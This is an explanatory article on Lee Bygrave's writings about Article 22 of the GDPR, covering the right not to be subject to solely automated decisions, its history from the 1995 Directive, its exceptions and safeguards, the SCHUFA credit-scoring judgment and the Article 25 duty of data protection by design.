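# Lee Bygrave's "Minding the Machine v2.0" and Article 22 of the GDPR on automated decisions

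## The chapter, its author and the law it examines

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer makes about them on its own. The usual examples are a bank's program that turns down a loan and recruitment software that rejects an applicant without any human review. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. Article 22 is still in place, though the law firm Hogan Lovells noted in 2026 that a pending package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, may clarify it.

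The legal scholar Lee Bygrave published "Minding the Machine v2.0", a short critical chapter on this right, in 2019. Bygrave is a professor at the University of Oslo and, according to Internet Policy Review's profile *Lee Andrew Bygrave*, directs the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law there. According to Singapore Management University's profile *Lee Andrew Bygrave*, he studied arts and law at the Australian National University, took his doctorate in Oslo in 2000, wrote two standard books on data protection law and has advised the European Commission and the Norwegian government.

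### Two decades of texts on one rule

Bygrave first wrote on the subject when the rule in force was Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive (the 1995 rule), the predecessor of Article 22. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) analysed the 1995 rule condition by condition. The paper appeared in Privacy Law and Policy Reporter, and Computer Law & Security Review reprinted it in 2001.

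He returned to the subject after the EU passed the GDPR. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, compared Article 22 with the 1995 rule. They found the protection stronger on its face but doubted that it would make much practical difference. In September of that year, Bygrave described his "hunch" that Article 22 would not increase the law's power over algorithms in a three-page paper for a London School of Economics collection, Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), *Algorithmic Regulation*. Six of the collection's nine contributors, including Bygrave, also wrote for a larger book of the same name, which Karen Yeung and Martin Lodge edited for Oxford University Press in 2019. "Minding the Machine v2.0" is his chapter in that book.

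Bygrave co-edited Oxford's 2020 article-by-article commentary on the GDPR and wrote its entries on Articles 22 and 25. The book covers the law up to 1 August 2019. *The EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Bygrave, Drechsler and colleagues, 2021), a free update, brings the commentary on 49 articles forward to the start of 2021. The last text in the series, *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights* (Bygrave, 2022), assesses the same provisions against a person's interest in understanding the world around them.

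The 2019 chapter runs from page 248 to page 262. After an introduction, it covers the 1995 rule in a section titled "Minding the Machine v1.0" and then spends about four pages on Article 22. The next section, "Moulding the Machine v1.0", covers Article 25, the duty to design systems so that they comply with the GDPR. The closing section is titled "Taming the Machine?". The commentary has 21 pages on Article 22 alone, so it is the better source for detail, while the chapter gives Bygrave's overall judgement. According to the abstract of *Minding the Machine v2.0*, Articles 22 and 25 both aim to make automated decision systems more accountable, but both have "significant weaknesses" that will probably get in the way.

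### From the French law of 1978 to the 1995 rule

The rule began with the French data protection law of 6 January 1978. Under Section 2, judges appraising a person's conduct could not rely at all on automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality, while government offices and private firms could rely on it if it was not the sole basis of their decision. Section 3 gave everyone the right to know and dispute the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Portugal in 1991 and Spain in 1992 enacted similar provisions, but Bygrave counted fewer than a handful of countries with such rules before the directive.

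The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, put a version of the French idea into its first proposal for a directive in 1990. Its amended proposal of 1992 covered only decisions "adversely affecting" a person, but the final text omitted the word "adversely". The rule the EU adopted in 1995 required member states to give every person a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or significant effects and were based solely on automated processing intended to assess aspects of the person. The text listed work performance, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct as examples.

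A directive works through national legislation, and countries implemented this one differently. Norway gave people a right that they had to invoke. Belgium prohibited the decisions, with some exceptions. According to Mendoza and Bygrave, Italy barred courts and public authorities from making them but gave people only a qualified right to object when a private firm did.

The Commission explained its reasons in notes to the two drafts, and the 2000 article draws on both. In 1990 it worried that powerful institutions were building extensive profiles of individuals, and that people would lose any influence over decisions based solely on their "data shadow", the image of them in an institution's records. In 1992 it worried that human decision-makers may defer to the output of a sophisticated program, which has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate responsibility.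 This second worry fits the wording of the rule less well than the first, since an official who approves every score still formally makes the decision.

Bygrave read a further fear into these notes, that the recorded image of a person, which is thin and often misleading, will displace the person as the authority on who they are, causing alienation and a loss of dignity. He had already argued, in a 1995 essay with Berg, that the interest in human decision-making is not based solely on the possibility of machine error. If error were the only concern, a sufficiently accurate machine would remove the need for the rule, but an objection from dignity applies to accurate machines too. More than twenty years later, Bygrave still put the fear for human dignity first, with anxieties about mistakes and discrimination adding to it.

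### The "house of cards"

The 2000 article begins with two unusual features of the 1995 rule. First, the rule regulated a type of decision, much as administrative law does, whereas most data protection law regulates the processing of data. Second, it was the only provision of the directive, apart from a related right to information, that dealt directly with profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. Profiling has two stages: inferring a profile and treating someone in a certain way because of it. On its face, the rule restricted only the second stage.

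Bygrave found that four conditions had to hold together before anyone could invoke the right:

1. someone has made a decision;
2. the decision has legal or otherwise significant effects on the person it targets;
3. the decision rests solely on automated data processing;
4. the purpose of the data processed is to evaluate certain personal aspects of that person.

Bygrave gave "decision" a broad meaning, which covers adopting any attitude or stance towards a person. An organisation cannot escape the rule by calling the result a plan or advice if it is likely to act on that result. Even a web banner that adjusts itself to a visitor's browsing history could count. Bygrave answered the objection that deciding is a mental act by arguing that the logical steps of software are similar enough to those of a mind for the purposes of the rule, and that a human decision-maker remains in the background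 anyway, namely whoever is responsible for programming the software.

The second condition is met if a decision has legal effects, meaning that it alters or determines a person's rights or duties, or if it significantly affects the person. "Significantly" is harder to interpret. Bygrave doubted that it covered only economic harm, and thought that the insult of being judged by a machine might suffice in some circumstances. The person's own perception counts, but only to the extent that many other people would find it reasonable. He concluded that the effect must be significantly adverse, even though the drafters had removed the reference to adverse effects. A mailed brochure would normally not qualify. "Weblining", where a site charges a visitor more than others or withholds an offer because of their data, could qualify, and so could a psychometric test after which none of the applicants gets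 a job.

If "solely" in the third condition were read literally, the rule would cover no decisions, because people write the programs. Bygrave therefore proposed a relative test, under which a decision is solely automated if no human actively exercises real influence on its outcome, even if a person has formally signed it.

The fourth condition excluded more than one might expect, because Bygrave took "personal aspects" to mean aspects of a person's character: abilities, behaviour, preferences or needs. An automated analysis of a customer's payment history evaluates character, but a cash machine that refuses a withdrawal because the account is empty does not. He considered it uncertain whether the condition covered a program that decides pension eligibility from income and assets alone. Each figure reveals little about character, but together they form a rudimentary profile, and he thought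 there were solid grounds for including such a program.

Even when all four conditions were met, an exception could apply. The 1995 rule let an organisation automate a decision in the course of entering into or performing a contract if it granted the person's request or had suitable measures to protect their interests. National law could authorise other decisions, again with safeguards. Bygrave criticised the assumption that a person who gets what they asked for has nothing to complain about. His example is an applicant who is content with the loan a bank's automated service offers, unaware that the program has ignored facts about their life that would have earned them a larger loan on better terms. Even a successful objection only obliged the controller, the organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed, to review critically the criteria behind the decision, not to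 change them.

He concluded that the right "resembles a house of cards", since the failure of any one condition brings it down, and that common data practices of the time toppled it quite easily. He reached this conclusion even though he had read nearly every condition generously. The right was weak because its conditions were many and vague, and the preparatory documents did little to clarify them.

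Bygrave still saw a valuable principle in the rule, that fully automated assessments of a person's character should not be the sole basis of decisions that significantly affect that person's interests. He argued that this was a core principle of data protection law and that most if not all future laws around the world should contain it. The working party of EU data protection authorities ranked it lower, as an additional principle for specific types of processing. The "safe harbor" agreement of 2000 on data transfers to the United States left it out, and he expected other countries outside Europe to follow that example.

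The more pessimistic part of the article proved right in practice. Bygrave wrote in his contribution to Andrews and colleagues that, by 2017, the 1995 rule had never come before the Court of Justice of the European Union (the Court of Justice), whose reading of EU law binds national courts. Among national courts, only Germany's had dealt with it, and data protection authorities had seldom relied on it. He called it "a second class right". Mendoza and Bygrave cite a January 2014 case in which the German Federal Court of Justice ruled against the person who sued. The court held that a credit-scoring system fell outside the national version of the rule because the score only helped prepare the decision on credit, and a human made the final decision. Mendoza and Bygrave also found equivalents of the rule outside Europe, in Senegal, Angola, Lesotho, South Africa and Macau.

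### What Article 22 provides

Article 22 has four paragraphs. The first gives data subjects, the people whom the data concern, the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The second paragraph lifts this protection when the decision is necessary for a contract between the data subject and the controller, when EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable protective measures, or when the data subject has explicitly consented. Under the third paragraph, a controller that relies on contract or consent must give the data subject at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The fourth paragraph prohibits basing decisions under these exceptions on sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic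 origin or political opinions, unless the data subject has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases, suitable protective measures must be in place.

Set beside the 1995 rule, the wording differs at these points:

| Point | The 1995 rule | Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the right | National law, which each member state had to pass | The GDPR itself, which applies directly |
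| Kind of processing | Automated processing intended to evaluate "certain personal aspects" | Automated processing, "including profiling" |
| Effects other than legal ones | "significantly affects" | "similarly significantly affects" |
| Contract exception | Decision made in the course of entering into or performing a contract, if the person's request succeeded or suitable measures existed | Decision "necessary" for the contract, with safeguards in every case |
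| Consent exception | None | Explicit consent |
| Safeguards named | A chance to put one's point of view, as an example | Human intervention, expressing a view and contesting the decision, as a minimum |
| Sensitive data | No separate paragraph | Excluded, with two exceptions |

The EU also reworded a companion provision. The directive had entitled people to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR (the access right), they can ask for "meaningful information" about that logic, and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Neither provision expressly mentions an explanation of the reasons for a particular decision after it is made, as opposed to a general description of the system beforehand. Recital 71 of the GDPR does mention such an explanation, but recitals, which are paragraphs in the preamble of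 an EU law, guide interpretation and are not binding.

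## What counts as a solely automated decision

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. The bank buys a score from a credit agency, a number that estimates how likely she is to repay, and turns her down because the number is low. Article 22(1) covers the refusal if it is a decision, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. All three conditions seem to hold here, but small changes in how the bank handles applications can put any of them in doubt.

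### A decision

Article 22 keeps the word "decision", which Bygrave read broadly in the 2000 article, as long as whoever makes the decision is likely to act on it. The bank's refusal clearly qualifies. The agency's score is harder to classify, because the agency neither grants nor refuses loans. Yet if every bank that buys the score rejects all applicants below a certain number, the agency's calculation determines the outcome before any bank looks at the application.

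In his 2022 text, Bygrave conceded that it is often difficult to tell when someone has made a decision, especially where machine learning is involved. He cites an article by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale on decisions made in several stages. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) explain in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that one of Binns and Veale's subjects is triage, in which a program sorts cases into categories that determine how the organisation then handles them. For example, a bank might let a program immediately approve the applicants with the best scores and pass the others to staff. For the applicants passed to staff, the program has decided only who handles their case, and it is unclear whether that affects them significantly enough to count under Article 22.

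### "Solely" and the clerk at the bank

Bygrave uses a relative test for "solely", based on whether a human exercises real influence on the outcome. He supported it with the European Commission's 1992 note on the draft directive, in which the Commission objected to the "strict application" of a system's results. The Commission thought a bank could approve loans on a score alone, but should protect an applicant who scored low, for example by delaying its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

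During the negotiations on the GDPR, the European Parliament's civil liberties committee proposed to cover profiling based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The final text has only "solely", and Mendoza and Bygrave concluded that this is the only criterion. On their reading, heavy reliance on a score does not trigger the rule if a human really weighs the score before deciding.

Whether a decision is solely automated therefore depends on what the human does. According to Bygrave's 2022 text, the person may not "slavishly comply" with the program's recommendation but must actively consider its merits before deciding. EU data protection authorities took a similar position in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018). Under the guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating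 human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

If a clerk at the bank merely signs every refusal that the score suggests, the refusals are still solely automated. If the clerk reads the woman's file, considers her income and explanations, and is free to approve the loan despite the score, Article 22(1) does not apply to the bank's decision, even if the clerk agrees with the score. The two clerks can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because an accurate score gives even a careful clerk few reasons to depart from it. A low rate of disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the decisions are solely automated.

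Psychological research suggests that careful human review of a computer's output may be less typical than it seems. Bygrave cites a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer. They found that people missed events the computer failed to flag, and followed its recommendations even when their training and other reliable indicators contradicted them. Bygrave notes that some scholars imply that many decisions made with AI support therefore fall within Article 22(1), despite the human involvement.

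In the few court cases that Bygrave found, however, the courts tended to find that the system was not fully automated. He cites three. In a 2014 credit-scoring case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a decision is automated only if the responsible body bases it on the score alone, without examining the substance any further. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague considered a digital questionnaire that assessed the psychological condition of people applying for gun licences. In December 2020 Austria's Federal Administrative Court considered a system that the public employment service used to estimate job-seekers' prospects. Thouvenin and colleagues describe a contrary ruling from 2021, in which the Amsterdam District Court held that Article 22 covered the taxi app Ola's process for declaring rides invalid and imposing deductions or fines on drivers.

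### Whether profiling is necessary

Bygrave has changed his reading of the phrase "automated processing, including profiling". In 2017 he and Mendoza treated profiling as a necessary part of any decision under Article 22. By the 2020 commentary he regarded it as one of two alternatives, so automated processing without profiling is enough. A footnote in the 2022 text calls this "the better view", at least of the law as it stands, and lists the 2017 chapter among the works that take the opposing view.

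The later reading fits the wording better, since "including" profiling implies that automated processing can also occur without it. Recital 71 gives the earlier reading some support, because it describes a decision "evaluating personal aspects" of the data subject. The Working Party sided with the later reading. Its example is a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence, an automated decision that need not involve profiling. If the size of the fine depended on the driver's record over time, the decision would be based on profiling.

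The difference matters if the bank never buys a score and its program refuses the loan only because the applicant's account holds less than a required minimum. The bank learns little about her character from her balance, so the 2017 reading probably leaves this refusal outside Article 22. The later reading covers it if its effects are serious enough. On that reading, a cash machine that declines a withdrawal for lack of funds also makes an automated decision, but the effect is usually too small for Article 22 to apply. Bygrave thinks that many if not most of the systems within Article 22(1) will involve profiling anyway, which limits the practical importance of the dispute.

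### Legal or similarly significant effects

The Working Party's examples of legal effects include cancelling a contract, denying a housing benefit that the law grants and refusing entry to a country. Refusing a loan normally doesn't change the applicant's legal rights, so Article 22 covers it only if the effect is similarly significant. It clearly is, because recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

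Other cases are less clear. The Working Party infers from the word "similarly", which the GDPR added, that the effect must be comparable to a legal one. It mentions decisions on access to credit, health services, jobs and education. In its view, most targeted advertising does not have such an effect, but repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty might. It also gives the example of a credit card company that lowers a customer's limit because of how other people in the area behave.

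In 2000, Bygrave suggested that the insult of being judged by a machine might sometimes be significant enough. The added word also makes this suggestion harder to defend, because an insult alone is difficult to compare with the loss of a benefit or a contract. His 2022 text still lists the effects of a decision among the uncertainties of Article 22. But he also relies on this condition to defend the rule against critics who doubt that machine decisions are a special problem, some of whom expect machines to decide more fairly than people. He replies that Article 22 targets only those machine decisions whose effects call for special scrutiny.

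### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Even when all three conditions hold, the effect of Article 22(1) is disputed. If it is a prohibition, a bank that cannot rely on the exceptions for contract, law or consent breaks the law with its first automated refusal and risks a fine even if nobody complains. If it is a right that people must invoke, the bank may automate its refusals and has to involve a human only when an applicant objects. Applicants are unlikely to object if they don't know that a program made the decision.

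The Working Party read Article 22(1) as a general prohibition because this protects people without requiring them to act. It cited recital 71, under which such decision-making "should be allowed" in the excepted cases, implying that it is otherwise forbidden. This reading surprised the British education technology body Jisc. Its response to the draft guidelines, *Article 29 guidelines on profiling and automated decision making* (2017), quoted an earlier statement in which the Working Party had referred to a right to refuse a decision or have it reconsidered.

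The consent exception is a strong argument for reading Article 22 as a prohibition. If people had to object to be protected, anyone content with an automated decision could stay silent, and the law would not need an exception for consent. Supporters of this reading also cite the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement, which expressly prohibits such decisions unless a law authorises them, and argue that the two laws should match.

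Luca Tosoni's *The right to object to automated individual decisions* (2021) made the most thorough case that Article 22(1) creates a right people may exercise at their discretion, based on the provision's text, context and purpose. Article 22(1) uses the word "right", as the 1995 rule did, and it is in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of the data subject. One objection is that this reading makes the safeguard of human intervention in Article 22(3) redundant. Tosoni replied that the safeguard applies only where an exception has removed the right in Article 22(1), so the two never overlap.

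Thouvenin and colleagues also concluded that Article 22(1) is not a prohibition, though they counted most scholars on the other side. They accepted that the consent exception is a strong argument for a prohibition, and they gave the word "right" limited weight because the GDPR contains so many drafting errors. They relied more on the duty to inform people about automated decision-making "referred to in" Article 22(1), which they considered pointless if that paragraph banned the practice. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the phrase may only identify a type of decision, including decisions that an exception permits. They also argued that a prohibition would conflict with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, then still a proposal, which generally allows AI systems that make such decisions. They added that if the aim is to protect human dignity, letting people choose between a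 human and a machine serves it better than a ban.

Bygrave's position shifted. In 2000 he read the 1995 rule as requiring member states to grant people a right, but allowing states to leave it to each person whether to use it. Thouvenin and colleagues count the 2017 chapter by Mendoza and Bygrave among the works that read Article 22 as a prohibition, although they also cite it for some of the arguments that it is a right. They say "Minding the Machine v2.0" leaves the question open but gives arguments for a right. In the 2022 text Bygrave called a right "the better view", at least of the law as it stands, because it fits the wording, the legislative history and other provisions of the GDPR. He acknowledged that a prohibition would give Article 22 more force.

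National law and national courts tended to treat Article 22(1) as a prohibition. France wrote a prohibition into its data protection act, as Stockholm University's *Does the GDPR Prohibit Automated Decision-Making?* notes. The Austrian court in the job-seekers case, the Amsterdam court in the Ola case and the court in The Hague in a welfare fraud case all called Article 22(1) a prohibition without explaining why.

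### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 on 7 December 2023, in a case that closely resembles the loan example. According to the judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to intervene, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

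The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract with the person. Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) gives two reasons for this. First, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so in practice the score determined the outcome. Second, there would otherwise be a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, the agency would not have to disclose its logic under the access right (later at issue in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment), and the bank could not disclose that logic because it did not know it.

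The ruling supports Bygrave's broad notion of a decision, since the Court treated SCHUFA's score as a decision even though the agency called it mere information for clients. It fits less well with his 2022 statement that Article 22 is irrelevant when a system only supports a human decision. The Court kept the "solely" requirement by treating the earlier, fully automated step at the agency as the decision. But its test of whether the client "draws strongly" on the score comes close to "predominantly", a word EU lawmakers had left out of Article 22.

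The judgment goes against Bygrave's later view, shared by Tosoni and by Thouvenin and colleagues, that Article 22 creates a right rather than a prohibition. According to DataGuidance, the Court considered this kind of scoring prohibited in principle by Article 22, and left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German law contains a valid exception. A prohibition in principle applies whether or not anyone objects. The Court's reading binds national courts, so it outweighs the scholarly arguments for a right, however good they are.

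Under the judgment, the agency in the loan example can be a decision-maker as well as the bank. If the clerk always follows the score, both the bank's refusal and the agency's score count as solely automated decisions. If the clerk really reviews each file, the bank's refusal falls outside Article 22, but whether the score counts depends on how strongly the bank relies on it overall. The judgment does not change the status of the refusal for lack of funds, because that refusal involves no bought score.

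Genicot sees a practical difficulty in the same score being a decision when one bank buys it and only information when another does. The agency has to inform people before it processes their data, and at that point it may not know how its clients will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers may use such scores too. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and points to a United States law that requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers regardless of how others use them. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had suggested a test that might ease the problem a little. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, he referred to clients who rely strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice", which shifts attention from the individual case to the client's habits.

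### Going around the conditions

Bygrave argued in 2022 that courts and regulators can often avoid these questions by applying more general principles, such as fairness and proportionality. His main example is the welfare fraud case, which the District Court of The Hague decided on 5 February 2020. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from several agencies and produce reports on people who might be worth investigating for fraud. The government did not disclose key details of how the system worked.

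The court did not decide whether SyRI met the conditions of Article 22. Instead, it examined the legislation behind the system under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It held that a state that pioneers intrusive technology has a "special responsibility" to strike a fair balance. The legislation failed to do this because the system processed large amounts of many kinds of data, the public could not learn how it worked, and the review mechanisms were deficient. The secrecy also made it harder for the government to show that the intrusion was proportionate. The government did not appeal, and it scrapped SyRI.

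The GDPR also requires controllers to process personal data fairly, whether or not a decision is solely automated. In August 2020 Norway's data protection authority issued a draft decision against the International Baccalaureate Organization, which had used an algorithm to set the final grades of students who could not sit exams during the pandemic. The authority considered the grading system, and the failure to explain it fully, unfair. It could reach that view without deciding whether the grades were solely automated decisions.

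If courts usually relied on general principles instead of Article 22, the article might lose much of its practical relevance, and Bygrave doubted its long-term usefulness for this reason. In the SCHUFA case, however, the Court of Justice directly answered the question of what counts as a decision. Bygrave also warned that judges who apply general principles through "woolly interest-balancing processes" to rule against an opaque system may produce a decision that is itself hard to understand, which he calls "grey-box" decision-making. He therefore thought that Article 22 would remain useful for making the general principles more definite, and that courts and regulators must explain clearly how they apply those principles.

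## Exceptions, safeguards and the duty to design systems for compliance

A bank's automatic refusals may be lawful even if they meet every condition of Article 22(1), because the protection does not apply if any of the exceptions in Article 22(2) for contract, law or consent is met. Lenders, insurers and employers will usually try to use the contract exception, because they are deciding whether to enter into a contract.

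### Contracts and the undervalued loan

Under the contract exception in the 1995 rule, an organisation needed "suitable measures" only if it turned a request down. This was based on the assumption that people who get the contract they want have no cause for complaint, which Bygrave called "fallacious" in 2000.

Bygrave's example was a bank customer who is pleased with an automated loan offer, unaware that the program has left out facts in her favour. Under the 1995 exception she counts as better off, because the only comparison is with having no loan, although a fuller assessment would have produced a better offer, possibly a much better one. Bygrave had introduced the example to show that a decision can significantly affect someone who sees nothing wrong with it, but he noticed that the exception could remove this same decision from the rule.

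He added the case of an applicant who gets a job solely because of a psychometric test. She may find it demeaning to be judged in this way, and the test may have failed to show that she was qualified for a better position. A more accurate test would fix the second problem, but she might still find it demeaning.

The GDPR no longer distinguishes between granted and refused requests. A controller that relies on a contract must show that the automated decision is "necessary" for entering into or performing it, and must provide the safeguards in Article 22(3) whether it grants or refuses the request. The woman with the undervalued loan can therefore ask for a human to look at her case. But she will ask only if she suspects that something is wrong, and people who are happy with an offer seldom suspect a problem.

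How much the word "necessary" adds depends on how strictly one reads it. Hardly any loan decision qualifies if automation is necessary only where no human could do the job, since bank staff assessed applications long before computers did, but almost every loan decision qualifies if saving money is enough. The Working Party's guidelines fall between these readings. They require the controller to consider whether a less intrusive method would be as effective, but accept that volume can make routine human involvement impractical, for example when a company receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. In his paper for Andrews and colleagues, Bygrave thought that the GDPR had tightened the test but that the effect would depend on how strictly it was interpreted.

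### Consent and legal authority

The GDPR added a consent exception that the 1995 rule lacked, and Bygrave regarded this as a step backwards. His example in the same 2017 paper is weblining, or charging some website visitors more because of their data. The 1995 rule potentially covered this practice, but the GDPR might permit it if the visitor has agreed. He expected the exception to reduce protection in practice because most people are in a weak position when they deal with banks, insurers and online services.

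The GDPR's general rules on consent narrow the consent exception somewhat. Under Article 7(4) and recital 43, consent is suspect if a company makes a contract conditional on agreeing to processing that the contract does not need. Suppose the bank tells an applicant to accept an automated decision or go elsewhere. Her consent is probably not free if automation is unnecessary for the loan, and if it is necessary, the bank can use the contract exception instead. The consent exception therefore matters most when she has a real alternative, such as waiting a few days for an employee to read her file.

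The safeguards in Article 22(3) do not apply to decisions authorised by law. Instead, the authorising law must itself contain "suitable measures" to protect the person, which Article 22 does not list. The 1995 rule used the same phrase and gave the example of arrangements that let people put their point of view. Bygrave argued in 2000 that such arrangements had to let the person express their view before the decision was final, and ensure that those formally responsible for the decision received that view and took it into account.

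In 2022 Bygrave went further, arguing that where the state exercises authority over citizens, suitable measures will often have to include a right to human review, and that human rights law and administrative law may also require one. This argument is weaker for private companies that automate decisions under a statute. As he had noted in 2000, some countries' administrative law gives people broad rights of appeal against government bodies but none against private organisations. Each member state also writes its own statutes authorising automated decisions, so protection may be stronger in some countries than in others. Bygrave warned in 2017 that such differences could undermine the GDPR's aim of harmonising the law.

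### How the layers fit together

Article 22(4) adds a condition to every exception when a decision is based on sensitive data. Suppose an insurer's program decides on life cover from an applicant's medical history. Even if the decision is necessary for the contract, the insurer still needs the applicant's explicit consent to the use of her health data, or a law based on substantial public interest.

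| Exception | What the controller must show | Safeguards for the person | Extra condition for sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The decision is necessary for entering into or performing the contract | At least human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to contest the decision | Explicit consent to use the data, or a law based on substantial public interest |
| Law | EU or national law authorises the decision | The "suitable measures" in that law | The same |
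| Consent | The person has explicitly consented to the decision | The same as for a contract | The same; the consent must also cover the sensitive data |

Bygrave, in his 2022 text, calls these provisions "intricate, complex and clumsily structured". One odd result is that people who give up the protection of Article 22(1) by consenting keep a guaranteed right to human intervention, while people whose parliament has removed the protection have only the safeguards that parliament chose.

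### Human review and the case for machines

Bygrave concluded in 2022 that Article 22's "most valuable achievement" is an unqualified right to demand proper human review of a fully automated decision. The right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a statute that authorises such a decision may provide other safeguards. Within these limits, a company cannot avoid review by signing a contract or obtaining consent. Bygrave had pointed out in 2017 that this might reduce companies' incentive to seek either.

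Review also suits what people often want. Bygrave quotes Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who observed that in many well-known stories of algorithmic harm, the person wants the decision "simply not to have occurred" and has little use for an explanation. A reviewer with the power to change the outcome can help such a person. Whether the right to contest a decision also includes a right to reasons is a separate dispute.

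In 2017 Bygrave wrote that if people rarely invoked their rights under Article 22(3), the overall effect on the automation of business might be "negligible", as it had been under the 1995 rule. Five years later he thought the new provisions were unlikely to go unused as the old ones had. But he left open whether many people would use them, and expected much to depend on how vigorously data protection authorities and, to a lesser extent, courts promoted them.

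The reviewer also needs to consider what the applicant says, including facts the program never had, since missing facts are the entire problem in the undervalued-loan case. A clerk who enters the same data into the same program and reports the same score has not reviewed the decision. Reviewers tend to defer to computers as much as the original decision-makers do.

Some scholars doubt that a human should have the last word. Kamarinou, Millard and Singh argued in *Machine Learning with Personal Data* (2016) that machines may soon overcome certain limitations of human decision-makers and produce "demonstrably fair" decisions. They suggested that in some contexts it might already make sense to let people appeal to a machine against a human's decision, rather than the other way round. If a program treats similar loan applicants alike and a loan officer does not, human review could bring back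 prejudice that automation had removed.

Bygrave replies that Article 22 targets only decisions whose effects call for special scrutiny. This answers the complaint that the rule is too broad, but it does not fully meet the objection that machines may be fairer than people. Fairness is more important when a decision matters more, so if machines really are fairer, that is a reason to prefer them for loans and jobs in particular.

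His older argument from dignity, which applies even to accurate machines, is a better answer. The safeguards also help, because Article 22(3) lets an applicant who trusts the program accept its decision. But someone who thinks a loan officer was prejudiced has no right under Article 22 to have a machine decide again. Bygrave recognises that human decisions can be opaque too. He mentions the arcane credit scoring of the United States before the 1970s and cronyism in the allocation of French childcare places, and quotes Malcolm Langford's view that the aim should be to minimise danger whether it comes from a machine or a human. That principle would also support a right to appeal from a human to a machine wherever humans were the greater danger.

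### Building the rules into the system

Human review is difficult if the controller does not understand its own system. Bygrave expected in 2017 that this would weaken Article 22 in practice, because extremely complex and opaque systems were "increasingly the rule rather than the exception". In 2022 he wrote more cautiously that automated decision systems used machine learning less often than people commonly assumed, and that many government systems, such as those that calculate welfare benefits, applied fixed legal rules. Opacity also varied among machine learning systems, since a simple decision tree is much easier to explain than a deep neural network.

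In 2000, Bygrave had already argued that the directive's right to "knowledge of the logic involved" implied a modest duty to prepare for review. Under this duty, organisations had to understand and document the logic of their automated steps and keep the documentation readily available. At a minimum, the documentation had to list the categories of data and describe the role each played in the decision.

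Article 25 of the GDPR is more ambitious. It requires "data protection by design and by default", which means controllers must build the principles of data protection into their systems and set defaults that limit processing to the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. In *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, Yeung and Bygrave (2021) write that the duty covers software, hardware, business strategies and organisational practices. The duty is meant to make the GDPR largely self-enforcing. A bank that took it seriously would keep irrelevant data out of its lending program and would let a reviewer see which factors lowered a score and overrule the result.

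Yeung and Bygrave also cite an argument by Emre Bayamlıoğlu that Article 25 requires controllers to design machine learning models so that humans can interpret them more easily, as long as this is technically and economically feasible. On this reading, Article 25 makes the safeguards in Article 22 workable. The feasibility condition limits this duty considerably, though, since a bank can argue that a more interpretable model would predict defaults less accurately and so cost it money.

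In the 2022 text Bygrave made two criticisms of the GDPR that also apply to Article 25. The first is that the GDPR is directed primarily at controllers and at processors, the organisations that handle data on a controller's behalf, and neither necessarily takes part in the basic design of the models and algorithms. If the bank buys its lending program from a software company, Article 25 binds the bank, although the company made most of the important design choices. The bank can demand changes or choose another supplier, but a small bank buying a standard product has little bargaining power. This is less of a problem for a credit agency like SCHUFA that runs its own scoring system, because the agency is itself a controller.

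Bygrave's second criticism is that the GDPR is written in "dense, often vague legalese" that communicates poorly with engineers and others without specialised legal training. For example, an instruction to process data fairly is harder to turn into a software test than an instruction to delete records after 90 days. He concludes that one cannot simply assume the law will do much in practice to encourage work on explainable AI, even though it has similar aims.

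Another problem Yeung and Bygrave identified is that extremely broad qualifications in Article 25 leave controllers considerable discretion. They noted, however, that data protection authorities had already issued fines for breaches of it. Article 25 is therefore enforceable despite its vague wording, but a fine imposed after a system is built does less than a clear instruction would have done while engineers were building it.

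Article 35 of the GDPR supplements the design duty by requiring controllers to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Such processing includes systematic and extensive evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, even if a human takes part in them. A bank therefore cannot avoid the assessment by having a clerk examine each file, although real examination would take its decisions outside Article 22(1).

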